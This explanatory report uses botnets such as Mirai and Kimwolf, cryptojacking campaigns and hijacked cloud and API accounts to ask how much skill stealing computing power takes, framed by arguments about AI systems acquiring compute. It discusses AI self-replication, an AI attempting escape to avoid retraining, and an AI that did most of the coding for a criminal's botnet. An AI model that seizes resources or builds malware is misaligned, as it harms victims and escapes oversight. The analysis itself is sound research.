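# Stolen computing power: what botnets, cryptojacking and hijacked cloud accounts show about how much knowledge it takes

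## What does it mean for access to computing power to forgive ignorance?

Stolen computing power is computation run on other people's machines or accounts without the owners' consent, and usually without their knowledge. Criminals have been taking it for more than twenty years, mostly for money. They use the machines to send spam, flood websites with traffic until they fail, or generate cryptocurrency. The standard term is compute hijacking, which has its own entry under *Resource Hijacking* (2024) in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques. Servers and rented cloud systems attract thieves because they have more capacity, but thieves also use ordinary personal computers.

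Some of these thieves knew rather little about computers, so their history bears on an argument about artificial intelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that more computation would help an artificial agent with almost any goal, though an agent that can't acquire resources easily may find it not worth the effort. Some later writers think acquiring computing power would be easy. *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, a blog post about AI systems that copy themselves, describes the ordinary chores of opening an account with a cloud provider, paying for a machine, installing a copy of the model and starting it. The fictional AI model in *GPT-2030 and catastrophic drives* instead breaks into small data centres or large networks of infected computers.

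Other writers expect early attempts to go wrong where people can see them. *The bullseye framework*, an essay sceptical of AI doom, argues that an AI system will have its worst flaws in work its makers never meant it to do. *Preparing for a warning shot* adds that a model might make a clumsy attempt early if it expects its developers to retrain or replace it soon.

The history of computer crime can help show whether someone who tries to get computing power while knowing little tends to succeed. It cannot settle whether an AI system would try at all. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) separates the claim that something would help with many goals from the claim that many agents would pursue it, and computer crime is poor evidence for either.

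### Four routes to other people's computers

Infecting devices is the oldest of the routes examined here. A botnet is a set of infected devices that one operator commands without their owners' consent. The word combines "robot" and "network", according to *Botnet*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST. A device typically joins when its user opens a malicious attachment or visits a compromised website. The malicious program then contacts a command server, a computer the operator uses to send orders, and waits.

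Goodman (2017), in *A Survey of Advances in Botnet Technologies*, pointed out that 5% of each machine's processor, taken from hundreds of thousands of machines, adds up to something like a supercomputer. At 200,000 machines, 5% equals 10,000 whole computers. A botnet is less capable than this comparison suggests, because a supercomputer's processors exchange data quickly and scattered home computers don't. Botnets also supply internet addresses. A website can easily block one address that sends it junk, but not thousands that look legitimate. Many operators built botnets for the addresses and hardly used the processors, so a large botnet is good evidence of access to devices but weaker evidence that their computing power was used.

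A single command server is simple to set up but leaves the botnet fragile, because defenders who find the server's address can block it. Operators responded with peer-to-peer botnets, the first of which Goodman dates to 2006. In these, infected devices pass orders to one another instead of relying on a single server, though the orders travel more slowly.

Cryptojacking turns stolen computing power directly into money by mining cryptocurrency on other people's computers without their consent, through a browser, malware or a cloud account. A cryptocurrency such as Bitcoin uses a shared ledger of payments, and computers around the world compete to add the next batch. To win, a computer must find a number that gives a result below a set target when a fixed mathematical function scrambles it together with the contents of the batch. Nobody knows a shortcut, so the computer keeps guessing and checking.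 Whoever finds a valid number first collects a reward in new coins.

Each guess is independent of the others, so miners can split the work among any number of machines by giving each its own range of numbers to try. A mining pool combines many miners' work and divides the reward according to how much computation each contributed, so a slow machine that might never win alone still earns small payments. Pools also keep payment records that researchers can study. Botnets and mining overlap, since an operator can set a botnet to mine, but the infected-device route is about how operators gather machines, and the mining route is about what they earn from the processors.

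Stealing computing power through a cloud account doesn't require infecting a device. A cloud provider rents out computers in its data centres, and a customer can start one within minutes and pay for the time used. The provider identifies the customer by a credential, such as a password, an access key (a long string that programs use in place of a password) or a session token (proof that someone has already logged in). Anyone who has the credential can start machines at the account owner's expense. Providers set quotas on how much each customer may run, and may have to approve an increase. According to MITRE ATT&CK's *Modify Cloud Compute Infrastructure*, intruders sometimes request the increase from inside the victim's account.

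The newest route is access to AI models. AI companies sell the use of their models through an application programming interface, or API, which lets one program send requests to another. The customer's software sends text to the company, which runs the model on computers it controls, returns the answer and charges by the amount of text. A key again identifies the payer. Using or reselling this access with stolen credentials is called LLMjacking, after "large language model", and MITRE ATT&CK classes it as a hijacking of cloud services, in which the victim may face a large bill and exhausted quotas. A thief can do less with this access than with a stolen cloud account, which can run any program, because a model's API returns only the model's answers.

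### Measuring how forgiving a goal is

A goal is forgiving of ignorance when people with little specialized knowledge often reach it, because failed attempts are cheap and seldom end the effort. That definition contains four quantities, and a goal can be lenient on one and harsh on another:

- *p*, the chance that an ill-informed attempt works
- *c*, the cost of an attempt that fails, in money and time
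- *q*, the chance that a failure gets the operator stopped for good
- *T*, how long a success lasts before the operator loses the computing power

A little arithmetic shows why *p* alone says so little. Suppose an operator keeps trying until an attempt works or a failure ends the effort, with the same odds each time. The chance of eventually succeeding is then

*S* = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*).

An incompetent operator whose attempts work 1% of the time has a chance of eventual success, *S*, of about 91% if one failure in a thousand is final, but only about 9% if one in ten is. A far more capable operator, whose attempts work half the time, also reaches about 91% when one failure in ten is final. These numbers are invented, but in general persistence can make up for a lack of skill when failures are rarely final.

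An operator can keep trying only if they can afford to fail, so the cost of each failure, *c*, matters. In the lenient case, the incompetent operator fails about 90 times on average before succeeding or being caught. Those failures would cost $900 in total at $10 each and $900,000 at $10,000 each. At the higher price, most people would give up long before the police caught them.

The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, but ignorance can make that assumption false. An operator who misunderstands something basic may repeat the same mistake a hundred times and fail every time. Learning from failures has the opposite effect, making later attempts more likely to succeed. So a low success rate among beginners could mean that most would eventually succeed, or that a few had the necessary knowledge and the rest would never succeed.

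*p* is probably the hardest of the four quantities to estimate. Researchers write about botnets that grew large and prosecutors about people they caught, but an amateur whose malware infected nobody leaves almost no trace. The estimate also depends on what counts as an attempt. An attempt on one randomly chosen device may have a tiny chance of success, while an attempt on ten million devices is almost certain to infect some of them.

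Much of the expense of running a botnet seems to fall on people who have already succeeded. *Business Model of a Botnet* (Putman, Abhishta and Nieuwenhuis, 2018) puts the price of a package for ZeuS, malware that criminals used to rob bank accounts, at between $700 and somewhat under $10,000. It puts maintenance at about $62,000 a year, based on what the developer could have earned by spending those hours on a lawful job. Someone who buys the package but never gets a botnet running loses only the purchase price.

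These costs also limit a more abstract argument for acquiring resources. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a short proof that having more options can never lower the best result an agent could expect, provided the old options keep their value and remain available at no extra cost. Theft usually fails to meet these conditions. A failed theft uses up money, and it can expose the thief and so close off options that were open before.

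A claim about how long stolen computing power lasts also needs to specify whether it refers to a machine, a server or a whole operation, because these have different lifespans. Mirai, malware that infects devices such as security cameras, disappears when the owner restarts the device, but Putman and colleagues observe that the operator can usually infect the same device again almost immediately, so the botnet continues even though each infection is brief. Command servers once stayed active for several years but now tend to have short lives, according to TechTarget's *command-and-control server (C&C server)*. A server's short life is little evidence of how long its operator stays in business. A thief can also lose a computer to another thief rather than to a defender, because some mining malware looks for rival miners on the machine and shuts them down.

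### Ignorance of what?

An operator can lack one of three kinds of knowledge and still have the others. Technical skill is the ability to find flaws in software and write working malware. Practical knowledge is knowing how to run the operation, including how to stay online when hosting companies receive complaints, how to get paid and whom to trust. Knowledge of a particular victim includes which machines the company owns, what it normally spends and who looks at the bill.

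Most rankings of criminals measure only technical skill. Putman and colleagues use a scale with four tiers. People on the bottom tier rely on others for the malicious code, the means of delivering it and the plan for using it. Those above them can build their own tools, and the top tier consists of organized, well-funded groups that discover new vulnerabilities and write programs to exploit them. Someone on the bottom tier may still be good at business. Goodman describes a market in which a spammer buys a list of addresses from one seller and rents a botnet from another, without needing to know how to build either. AI has recently become another substitute for technical skill. Trend Micro's *Six Minutes to Compromise* reports, based on a criminal's session logs, that an AI system handled design, coding and debugging for a live botnet, while the criminal supplied the aims and did 11% of the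 work.

Estimates of what attacks cost suggest that practical knowledge gets less attention than it deserves. Putman and colleagues reproduce security researcher Charlie Miller's estimate of the cost of staffing a force able to attack much of the digital infrastructure of the United States. The largest item is the people who maintain the infected machines, at $12.9 million out of $45.5 million, compared with $7.3 million for the people who write the programs that break in. The force is hypothetical, so this estimate is weak evidence. Putman and colleagues' own model of a bank-fraud botnet of 30,000 machines is closer to ordinary crime. In it, spreading the malware costs $2,805, while fees for the people who move the stolen money come to $564,000 a month.

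Mass infection requires almost no knowledge of a particular victim, because the operator tries to infect every machine within reach and keeps the ones where the attack works. Knowledge of the victim probably matters more in a cloud account, where defenders watch for activity that does not fit the customer's habits and an intruder who does not know those habits is more likely to stand out.

A case is therefore evidence only that an operator can do without the kind of knowledge this one lacked. A gang with no programmers but ten years' experience of laundering money shows that technical skill is dispensable, but not whether the gang could have managed without that experience. An AI system might well have the technical skill and lack the experience.

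### Detection, takedown and arrest

Detection, takedown and arrest have very different effects on an operator, though accounts of computer crime often confuse them. Detection means that somebody notices something wrong. For example, antivirus software flags a file, a cloud provider sees a jump in usage, or an owner wonders why a laptop is hot. In a takedown, police or companies coordinate to cut an operator off from infected devices, for instance by seizing command servers or by redirecting the devices to a sinkhole, a server that defenders run. An arrest removes a person from the operation.

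After detecting a botnet, defenders must study it, find a weakness and act on that weakness, as Goodman explains. Many detections never lead that far, and the operator loses one machine or one account. A takedown can end a whole botnet, which shortens *T*, but the operator may keep the code, the contacts and the experience, and can start again. To make an arrest, investigators have to connect the activity to a named person and find that person somewhere the authorities will cooperate. Arrest most plainly raises *q*, though some operators also quit from fright or lack of money. Infected devices can still carry the malware after the operator is in custody.

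Conditions can therefore be very forgiving even when detection rates are high. Suppose defenders notice 90% of the failures of the operator described earlier, whose attempts work 1% of the time. If every noticed failure stopped the operator, the chance of ever succeeding would be about 1%. If only one noticed failure in a hundred led to an arrest, and nothing else stopped the operator, the chance would be about 53%.

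## How do botnets gather other people's devices, and what did their makers know?

A botnet operator has to find devices with a weakness, infect them, keep control of them and earn something from them. Each of these four stages requires different knowledge.

A program can find devices by trying internet addresses at random and seeing which ones answer, since the older and still common form of address allows only about 4.3 billion. The operator still needs to know which weakness to look for. It can be a software flaw that nobody else has noticed, but it can also be a password that the manufacturer set and the owner never changed. Merit Network, which helped track the Mirai botnet, gives "admin/admin" as an infamous example.

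Infecting a device means getting a program to run on it. Cameras, routers and video recorders contain different kinds of processor, and a program built for one kind won't run on another, so somebody has to prepare several versions. They also have to automate the installation, because nobody can log in to 100,000 cameras by hand. A competent programmer can do this without discovering anything new, but a complete beginner would need somebody else's code.

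Commanding the devices depends more on practical knowledge, such as how to keep command servers online. The operator also needs domain names that lead infected devices to those servers. This gets harder as a botnet grows, because larger botnets attract more attention.

Zach Edwards, a researcher at the security company Infoblox, explained in CyberScoop's *Justice Department disrupts botnet networks that hijacked 3 million devices* that botnet operators often attack websites just to advertise the size of their botnets. They then make their money by renting the devices to other criminals, who use them for advertising fraud, breaking into accounts or hiding where their traffic comes from.

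### Mirai

In September 2016 the Mirai botnet, then less than two months old, used hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and video recorders to flood several well-known targets with traffic. One was Krebs on Security, a blog by the journalist Brian Krebs, which received 623 gigabits per second, 35 times as much as in the average attack on the site.

In *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, Antonakakis, April and colleagues (2017) reconstructed the botnet's history over seven months, mainly using a network telescope, a block of 4.7 million internet addresses with no ordinary devices behind them. Nobody has much reason to contact such an address, so most of what arrives comes from programs trying addresses at random. The researchers could recognize Mirai's messages because each contained a number that should have been random but, due to a quirk in Mirai's code, always matched the destination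 address. Of the 370 billion messages that reached the telescope, 116.2 billion had this match, whereas chance alone would have produced about 86.

Those messages came from 55.4 million addresses, a poor guide to the number of devices because internet providers often give a device a new address, so one camera can be counted many times. Antonakakis and colleagues instead counted the devices searching for victims at the start of each hour. The highest count was about 600,000, roughly 1% of the number of addresses.

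Mirai began on 1 August 2016 with a single computer, which spent about two hours searching for devices to infect. Some 40 minutes later, the first infected devices started searching too. There were 834 within a minute, 11,000 within ten minutes and about 64,500 within 20 hours. This was slow compared with earlier self-spreading programs. Mirai at first doubled about every 75 minutes, while Blaster, which attacked desktop computers in the 2000s, had doubled every nine minutes.

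When a device answered, Mirai tried ten username and password pairs, drawn at random from a list of 62. If one worked, it reported the device to a server, and a separate program logged in and installed the malware. A device that accepted only one pair on the list would let Mirai in on about one visit in six. Four visits gave Mirai roughly an even chance of getting in, and further visits were likely because so many infected devices were searching. Mirai spread to between 200,000 and 300,000 devices using passwords alone.

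The number of devices infected by Mirai jumped to its peak of 600,000 only after some versions began to exploit a flaw in home routers in late November 2016. The attack caused an outage at the German provider Deutsche Telekom. The number of infected devices soon fell, probably because the company quickly sent a fix to its customers' routers. Police arrested a suspect in the attack three months later.

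Guessing factory passwords was an old idea by then. Vervier and Shen point out in *Before Toasters Rise Up* that security researchers had known about the weakness for many years. An earlier malware family, BASHLITE, had used six usernames and 14 passwords. The Carna botnet, also older than Mirai, was the first to gather everyday internet-connected devices through their default logins, and had reached 420,000 devices. Mirai's makers added a faster search, a longer list of passwords and a program simple enough to run on many kinds of device.

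Antonakakis and colleagues concluded that "novice malicious techniques" could capture enough cheap devices to threaten some of the best-defended targets. The word "novice" fits the password guessing better than it fits Mirai's makers. Before the end of September they had produced a series of improved versions, which tried more passwords, hid themselves better and shut down competing malware. Computerworld called them "teen scammers" in a headline, but their age is little evidence of how well they could program. Building a botnet of this size took no new discovery, but Mirai isn't evidence that people who couldn't write software could have built it.

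### What other people did with Mirai's code

Better evidence about less skilled operators comes from the period after 30 September 2016, when Mirai's source code appeared on a hacking forum. Antonakakis and colleagues collected 1,028 samples of the malware, partly by setting up decoy devices for it to infect. They traced the command servers the samples reported to, which fell into 33 clusters that shared no infrastructure with each other. The researchers could not tie each cluster to a particular person, but there were clearly several operators, and some attacked each other. Mirai attacks targeted 47 of the 484 command servers.

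To compare the clusters, the researchers counted how often devices looked up each cluster's domain names at one large American provider. This is only a rough measure of size, since most infected devices were in other countries. The original botnet reached 58,335 lookups on its busiest day. A later cluster reached 61,440, although the researchers found no sign in its samples that anyone had developed the malware further. Another cluster, whose operator kept adding passwords, ranked 19th out of 33.

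This result seems to conflict with the claim in Arbor Networks' *Dipping Into The Honeypot* that whoever has the best list of logins will build the larger botnet. Many operators evidently agreed with that claim, because in one month Arbor, which defends networks against floods of traffic, recorded 1,005 login pairs that weren't on Mirai's original list. Perhaps the extra logins worked on few devices, or rivals had already taken over the devices where they worked. Either way, developing the code further was neither necessary nor enough to build a large botnet.

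The most famous Mirai attack came from the cluster with the undeveloped code. On 21 October 2016 it disrupted Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, making Amazon, Netflix, Twitter and others hard to reach. The same operator was attacking PlayStation, Xbox and other gaming services that day, and some of the PlayStation addresses depended on Dyn. Antonakakis and colleagues think the operator was probably targeting the gaming services and hit everyone else by accident. If so, the operator interrupted a good part of the web without adding anything to the code, and may not have understood what the target was connected to.

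The 33 clusters are useful because they include weak operators as well as strong ones. Only three passed 10,000 lookups in a day. But they leave out anyone who downloaded the code and never got a botnet running.

### Aisuru and Kimwolf

Aisuru appeared in late 2024 and, like Mirai, infected everyday devices. By mid-2025 its operators were launching record-breaking attacks, according to Krebs on Security (2026). A 69-second attack that September, which CyberScoop attributes to Aisuru, reached 29.7 terabits per second, almost 50 times the rate of Mirai's attack on Krebs's blog.

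In October 2025 Krebs on Security reported that the operators of the Aisuru botnet had moved into a quieter and more lucrative business, renting out hundreds of thousands of infected devices through residential proxy services. A residential proxy passes a customer's internet traffic through somebody's home connection, so it appears to come from an ordinary household. The proxy software often comes inside a free app or game, or on a cheap television box, and the household may never have knowingly agreed to it.

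The next botnet, Kimwolf, was a variant for Android devices that spread through these services. Someone used Aisuru to seed it in the same month. A home router normally stops outsiders from contacting the devices behind it, so searches like Mirai's miss most of them. Kimwolf's operators found a new way to reach these devices, which was to rent a proxy inside a home and have it pass requests to other devices on the same network. Proxy companies had rules against this, but their filters had a gap. The next step was, if anything, cruder than guessing passwords, because many of the television boxes and digital photo frames accepted instructions with no password at all. The manufacturer had left a testing feature switched on.

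Much of what outsiders know about the method comes from Benjamin Brundage, a 22-year-old computer science student who founded Synthient, a company that tracks proxy networks. Krebs on Security (2026) describes how Brundage bought and studied the television boxes that appeared most often in the Kimwolf botnet, and exchanged messages every day with its apparent creators. By early December, Kimwolf had almost doubled in size in a week, using the connections of one proxy company, IPIDEA, which advertised more than 100 million home connections. Synthient estimated that the botnet had over two million devices. The Chinese security company XLab estimated 1.8 million or more, and warned that the 2.7 million addresses it had seen did not each represent a separate device.

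Counts of Kimwolf's attacks differ far more. XLab estimated that the botnet issued 1.7 billion attack commands in three days of November 2025, according to The Hacker News (2025), while the US government later attributed just over 25,000 to it in total. XLab and the government must have counted different things. Raw command counts tend to overstate the number of attacks because servers repeat an order many times. For that reason, Antonakakis and colleagues had reduced 64,000 Mirai commands to 15,194 separate attacks.

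For several months, disrupting Kimwolf's servers achieved little. ThaiCERT's *Kimwolf Botnet Emerges as a Major Threat* (2026) reports that researchers at Lumen, an American network company, and their partners disrupted more than 550 command servers belonging to Kimwolf and Aisuru from early October. After one such effort, Brundage saw Kimwolf recover from almost nothing to two million devices in a couple of days, because its operators still knew how to get into the devices and that method still worked.

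Fixing the flaw that Kimwolf used to spread worked better. Brundage warned 11 proxy companies on 17 December, IPIDEA repaired its service within about a week, and Synthient published the flaw on 2 January 2026. Dozens of proxy companies then fixed their networks, and Kimwolf broke into smaller pieces. Google also took legal action against IPIDEA's network, which removed millions of devices from use as proxies, according to CyberScoop's *Google’s disruption rips millions out of devices out of malicious network*. But several new botnets began to copy how Kimwolf spread and to compete for the same devices.

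On 19 March 2026 the US Justice Department, with authorities in Canada and Germany, took down the infrastructure of the Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad botnets, which together had infected more than three million devices. JackSkid had also gotten into home networks. Investigators seized domain names and virtual servers, and more than 20 companies and organizations helped. According to the government, Aisuru issued over 200,000 attack commands, JackSkid at least 90,000 and Mossad about 1,000.

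It's still unclear who ran each botnet. In January, Krebs on Security wrote that Aisuru and Kimwolf appeared to be run by different groups, and that its own earlier reporting had probably blamed Aisuru for some of Kimwolf's early attacks. But in March it wrote that Aisuru had been used to seed Kimwolf. Both can be true, for example if Kimwolf's operators rented Aisuru or obtained its code.

Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old Ottawa man on 20 May 2026 on suspicion of building and operating Kimwolf. Krebs on Security's *Alleged Kimwolf Botmaster ‘Dort’ Arrested, Charged in U.S. and Canada* (2026) lists the Canadian charges as unauthorized use of a computer, possession of a device for such use or for mischief, and mischief in relation to computer data. In the United States he faces one count of aiding and abetting computer intrusion, which carries a maximum sentence of ten years. The Justice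 Department alleges that the operators sold other criminals access to the infected devices, according to The Hacker News (2026). No court has yet tested these allegations. Sources told Krebs on Security in March that the other main suspect was a 15-year-old in Germany.

The blog had already named the Ottawa man in February, after what it describes as his campaign against Krebs and a security researcher, which included flooding attacks, publishing private information and making false emergency calls to send armed police to a victim's home. Kimwolf's code also contained jokes about Krebs. Whoever ran the botnet had found a way into millions of homes but seems to have had little idea how to avoid making enemies. The botnet was also conspicuous because its devices checked for instructions so often that its domain names spent weeks at the top of a public ranking, above Google's and Apple's.

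More caution might not have been enough to avoid getting caught. In August 2025 US authorities arrested a 22-year-old Oregon man on suspicion of operating another botnet, Rapper Bot. According to the Justice Department, he and a partner had made sure never to attack Krebs's blog, hoping to attract less attention.

### XCPE, a botnet that customers bought

The people behind XCPE had a much easier way to get devices. Google announced in *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026) that it and its partners had dismantled a botnet of more than 1.3 million television boxes. Google assesses "with high confidence" that Videostrong, a Chinese company that designs and makes such boxes, built the botnet and ran it for profit. Slashdot's *Cops Bust Botnet of 1.3 Million Android TV Boxes* (2026) reports that the devices were in over 200 countries and that Japan's National Police Agency took part in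 the operation.

An operator in this position doesn't need to search for weak devices or guess passwords. Every sale delivers another infected machine, and the customer pays for it. Infections also last longer. A restart removed Mirai, but XCPE reinstalled itself (Muncaster, 2026, *Police and Tech Firms Team Up to Dismantle XCPE Botnet*). Google found the malware in many models and brands over several years and doubts that a rogue employee or an oversight was to blame.

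Videostrong did need some technical skill. Google requires makers of Android devices to pass security tests, and Videostrong got around them by loading the malware just after the buyer first switched the box on, according to Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026). A thief with the same skill but no factory could not have used this method. Videostrong also had other companies to sell its products. Synthient found the malware in boxes sold under the brand MECOOL, which became very popular after a YouTube channel with nearly 17 million subscribers endorsed them in 2023.

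The company made money by selling access to the boxes. Its customers installed software for advertising fraud and residential proxies, along with further malware. Many customers had other sources of devices, so Google expects that shutting down their command servers will cut off at least ten million more machines. That larger number describes the customers' reach, not the size of XCPE.

Similar botnets existed before XCPE. Google's *We're taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025) describes more than ten million devices that criminals had preloaded with malware. Krebs on Security (2026) recounts the FBI's warning that some devices were infected before purchase and others picked up malicious apps during set-up. In July 2026 the FBI seized hundreds of domain names linked to NetNut, a proxy service belonging to a publicly traded Israeli company, and accused it of running Popa,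 a separate botnet of television boxes.

Commercial operators have a business to lose, a weakness that anonymous ones lack. Google banned Videostrong from making devices with Google's apps preinstalled, but by then the company had sold infected boxes for several years, much longer than Kimwolf's operators kept their method secret.

### Discovery, persistence and published code

Of these botnets, Kimwolf is the most likely to have needed a discovery. Mirai reached 200,000 to 300,000 devices by exploiting a weakness that was already well known, and Carna had gathered even more in the same general way. The operator who attacked Dyn didn't need to write the malware. XCPE needed a trick to pass Google's tests, but its main advantage was commercial.

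Persistence worked for Mirai because a failed attempt used almost none of its makers' resources. The infected devices did the searching, and their owners paid for the electricity. The network telescope, which covered about 0.1% of internet addresses, received 116.2 billion messages in seven months, and all of them failed because there was nothing there to infect. If Mirai spread its messages evenly across all addresses, it must have sent something like 100 trillion in that time to reach a peak of 600,000 infected devices. In the terms used earlier, *p* was tiny for each attempt, but so were *c* and *q*.

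A discovery gives botnet makers access to devices that persistence alone can't reach. The router flaw briefly at least doubled Mirai's size, and Kimwolf's method opened home networks that earlier botnets had mostly left alone. It's unclear whether finding this method took exceptional ability. A student worked it out from the outside, although he ran a company that specialized in proxy networks and was talking to the people who seemed to be using the method. Only a handful of criminals appear to have known of it before January 2026. Once Synthient had described it publicly, other operators could copy it, though by then many proxy companies had blocked it.

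Persistence also stops working when the weakness goes away. Between September 2016 and February 2017, Mirai infections on the network of Telefónica Colombia, which had once had more of them than any other network, fell by 98.5%. Antonakakis and colleagues suspect that the provider took action. If it blocked the connection, other infected devices could keep trying the same 62 logins, but repetition would not improve their chances.

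## Which hijacked mining campaigns made money, and which failed?

Mining is one of the simplest ways to earn money from a hijacked computer. The operator only has to install a mining program and give it the addresses of a mining pool and a wallet, the account that receives the coins. The pool then pays the wallet automatically. By contrast, a bank thief has to move money out of the victim's account, and an operator who rents out a botnet has to find customers. Mining also works on computers that contain nothing worth stealing, and a slow connection matters little because the machines work independently.

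An operator can also earn money by mining on a botnet's processors while using its internet addresses for spam or click fraud (faking clicks on advertisements). Huang, Dharmdasani and colleagues pointed this out in *Botcoin* (2014), the first large study of botnets that mined Bitcoin.

The security company Symantec estimated that mining on ZeroAccess, a large botnet, would bring in $2,165 a day, too little to be worthwhile for anyone who paid for the electricity. The operators used their victims' hardware and electricity, so almost any income was profit.

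### The Bitcoin years

Huang and colleagues examined more than 2,000 pieces of malware from 2012 and 2013, found the operators' wallets and looked up the pools' payments in Bitcoin's public ledger. Ten operations had earned at least 4,500 bitcoins in two years, according to UC San Diego's *Using stolen computer processing cycles to mine Bitcoin*. Bitcoin's price rose from about $10 to about $1,000 in that time, so 4,500 coins could have been worth anywhere from $45,000 to $4.5 million, depending on when they were sold. Most operators moved their coins to an exchange within days, apparently to sell them, so the coins they mined early probably brought in little.

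These operators weren't very careful. Many joined public pools openly, where their computing power stood out, though the researchers had expected them to hide behind intermediary servers. Pool managers rarely reported them because they feared the operators would retaliate by flooding the pool with traffic. So detection was easy, but *q*, the chance that a failure stops the operator for good, was low.

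Mining was still a poor use of a large botnet. Wyke (2013) calculated that 500,000 ZeroAccess machines could earn about $645 a day if a bitcoin was worth $10, or $12,900 if it was worth $200. Click fraud brought in $90,000 to $200,000 a day. The operators switched the miner off, and Wyke suggested that they may have found the currency too unstable, too hard to cash out or too likely to attract attention.

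Wyke's calculation implies that ZeroAccess mined about 64 bitcoins a day. At that rate it would have mined 4,500 bitcoins in ten weeks, which is as many as Huang and colleagues traced to ten operations, including ZeroAccess. Perhaps much of the botnet wasn't mining most of the time, or the researchers missed many wallets. Either way, multiplying the number of infected machines by what each could earn is a risky way to estimate an operator's income.

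Bitcoin mining soon stopped paying, even on hijacked PCs. An operator with 10,000 PCs could make about $100 a day at the peak but less than $10 by early 2014, because much more computing power was competing for the same coins. Much of that power came from chips built only to mine Bitcoin, which ordinary computers could not match. Some operators tried Litecoin, which uses a different mathematical function.

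Most campaigns eventually settled on Monero, which launched in 2014. *Inadvertently Making Cyber Criminals Rich* (Bijmans, Booij and Doerr, 2019) explains that Monero's mining function needs a lot of fast memory, which ordinary processors already have built in. Specialized chips therefore had much less of an advantage. Monero also hides who pays whom, which is useful to anyone with illegal income.

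### 2,235 Monero campaigns

The best evidence on what mining malware earned comes from *A First Look at the Crypto-Mining Malware Ecosystem* (Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil, 2019). The researchers started with about 4.5 million distinct malware files from 2007 to early 2019, of which about 1.2 million were miners or programs that supported miners. They extracted wallet and pool addresses by inspecting the files and observing what they did in isolated test systems. They grouped files into one campaign if, for example, the files paid the same wallet, came from the same server or had arrived through the same parent program.

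The researchers then asked the pools how much each wallet had received. Monero's ledger doesn't show this, but many pools published their payments, so the operators had less privacy than they may have expected from a private currency.

By April 2019, at least 2,235 campaigns had received about 741,000 XMR (the unit of Monero), or at least 4.37% of all Monero in circulation. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil valued it at $58 million. The true amount was probably larger, because one popular pool, whose customers used 4,980 of the email addresses in the malware, did not publish its payments. The dollar value is less certain because nobody knows when the operators sold. The researchers used the exchange rate on the day of each payment where they knew the day, and an average of $54 per XMR elsewhere.

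Mining seems to take very little knowledge if success means receiving any money at all. Roughly nine in ten campaigns received something, since the researchers found only about 215 that had a Monero wallet but no payments they could trace. But the sample includes only malware that spread far enough for somebody to collect it, and the researchers generally required at least ten antivirus products to flag it. As with the botnets, anyone whose miner infected nobody is missing.

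Success looks much rarer if it means earning a substantial amount. Of the 2,235 campaigns, the ten that mined the most received about 441,000 XMR, or 60% of the total. One of them, which the researchers named Freebuf, mined 163,756 XMR, worth about $20 million. The following figures come from Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil's breakdown by earnings.

| XMR earned | Campaigns | Lasted under a year | Lasted about four years | Active after April 2018 change | Active after October 2018 change | Active after March 2019 change |
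|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | 2,013 | 69.6% | 0% | 24.6% | 9.1% | 2.7% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 154 | 11.0% | 3.2% | 57.8% | 27.3% | 13.0% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 53 | 1.9% | 9.4% | 49.1% | 18.9% | 5.7% |
| Over 10,000 | 15 | 0% | 53.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 13.3% |

The paper's text says that 99% of campaigns earned less than 100 XMR, but its breakdown shows 2,013 out of 2,235, or 90%. The breakdown is probably right, since its four groups add up to the correct total. The 99% would fit a limit of 10,000 XMR, so it may be a slip. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil's shorter conference version has the same conflict.

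At the average price of $54, 100 XMR was worth $5,400. That would be a poor return on a year of skilled work, but not on a ready-made miner that cost a few tens of dollars. Many of the 2,013 small campaigns may therefore have made a profit that satisfied their operators, but the low earnings do mean that most operators got little computation.

### Why the earnings were so unequal

The largest campaigns earned at least a hundred times as much as the smallest, partly because they lasted longer. About 70% of the smallest campaigns lasted less than a year, while 8 of the 15 largest ran for about four years. But four years is only eight times as long as six months, so the largest campaigns must also have earned far more per month.

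Starting early helped campaigns collect many coins. Seven of the 15 largest began in 2014, when Monero was new and they presumably had few competitors. But those coins were cheap. One campaign that began in September 2014 mined 20,694 XMR, worth only about $38,000 when the pools paid it, while another that began in June 2016 mined 22,520 XMR, worth about $5 million. Four of the ten largest campaigns by XMR earned less than $100,000 each. An operator's income therefore depended heavily on the price of Monero, which operators couldn't control however skilled they were at infecting computers.

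Technical sophistication seems to have mattered less than one might expect. To disguise their connections to mining pools, four of the 15 largest campaigns used alternative domain names for a pool, compared with 0.3% of the smallest campaigns, and three used intermediary servers, compared with 2.6%. Two of the 15 had paid a service to install malware on machines that were already infected. But Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil found none of these methods in most of the 15, and no campaign in the group consistently scrambled its code to hinder analysis. The researchers could only count methods they recognized, so the best operators may have used others.

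Some of the inequality could also come from how the researchers separated campaigns, since a campaign isn't necessarily one person or gang. They may have merged several operators into one large campaign because they all rented a service the researchers didn't recognize. They would also have counted one operator as several small campaigns if that operator used separate wallets and servers for each attempt. This second error seems especially important here, because an operator who failed nine times and then succeeded might appear as nine failures and one success by different people. But it's unlikely to account for most of the gap, because one campaign earned more than a fifth of the total.

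### Changes to Monero's algorithm

Monero's developers changed its mining algorithm on 6 April 2018, 18 October 2018 and 9 March 2019 to make specialized mining chips unprofitable. Honest miners only had to install new software, but criminals had to get it onto every infected machine, and those who had paid for installations might have to pay again. Infected machines that still ran the old version kept using the victims' electricity, but their results were worthless.

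These changes tested whether operators could maintain their mining campaigns. An operator had to notice that the algorithm was changing and still be able to replace the mining program on machines infected months or years earlier. Someone who can infect a machine may not be able to do this.

About 617 of the 2,235 campaigns were active at some point after the April change, 239 after the October change and 78 after the March change. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil write that about 72%, 89% and 96% of campaigns ceased operating at the three changes, which probably overstates the changes' effect. Those percentages are the shares of all campaigns with no activity after each date, so they include campaigns that had ended long before.

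The researchers don't report how many campaigns had ended by April 2018, but many probably had. About 43% of the 2,013 smallest campaigns had started in 2017 or earlier, and most small campaigns lasted less than a year. Others may have stopped because mining paid less. Varlioglu, Ozer and colleagues (2020) note in *Is Cryptojacking Dead after Coinhive Shutdown?* that Monero lost as much as 85% of its value in the year before March 2019.

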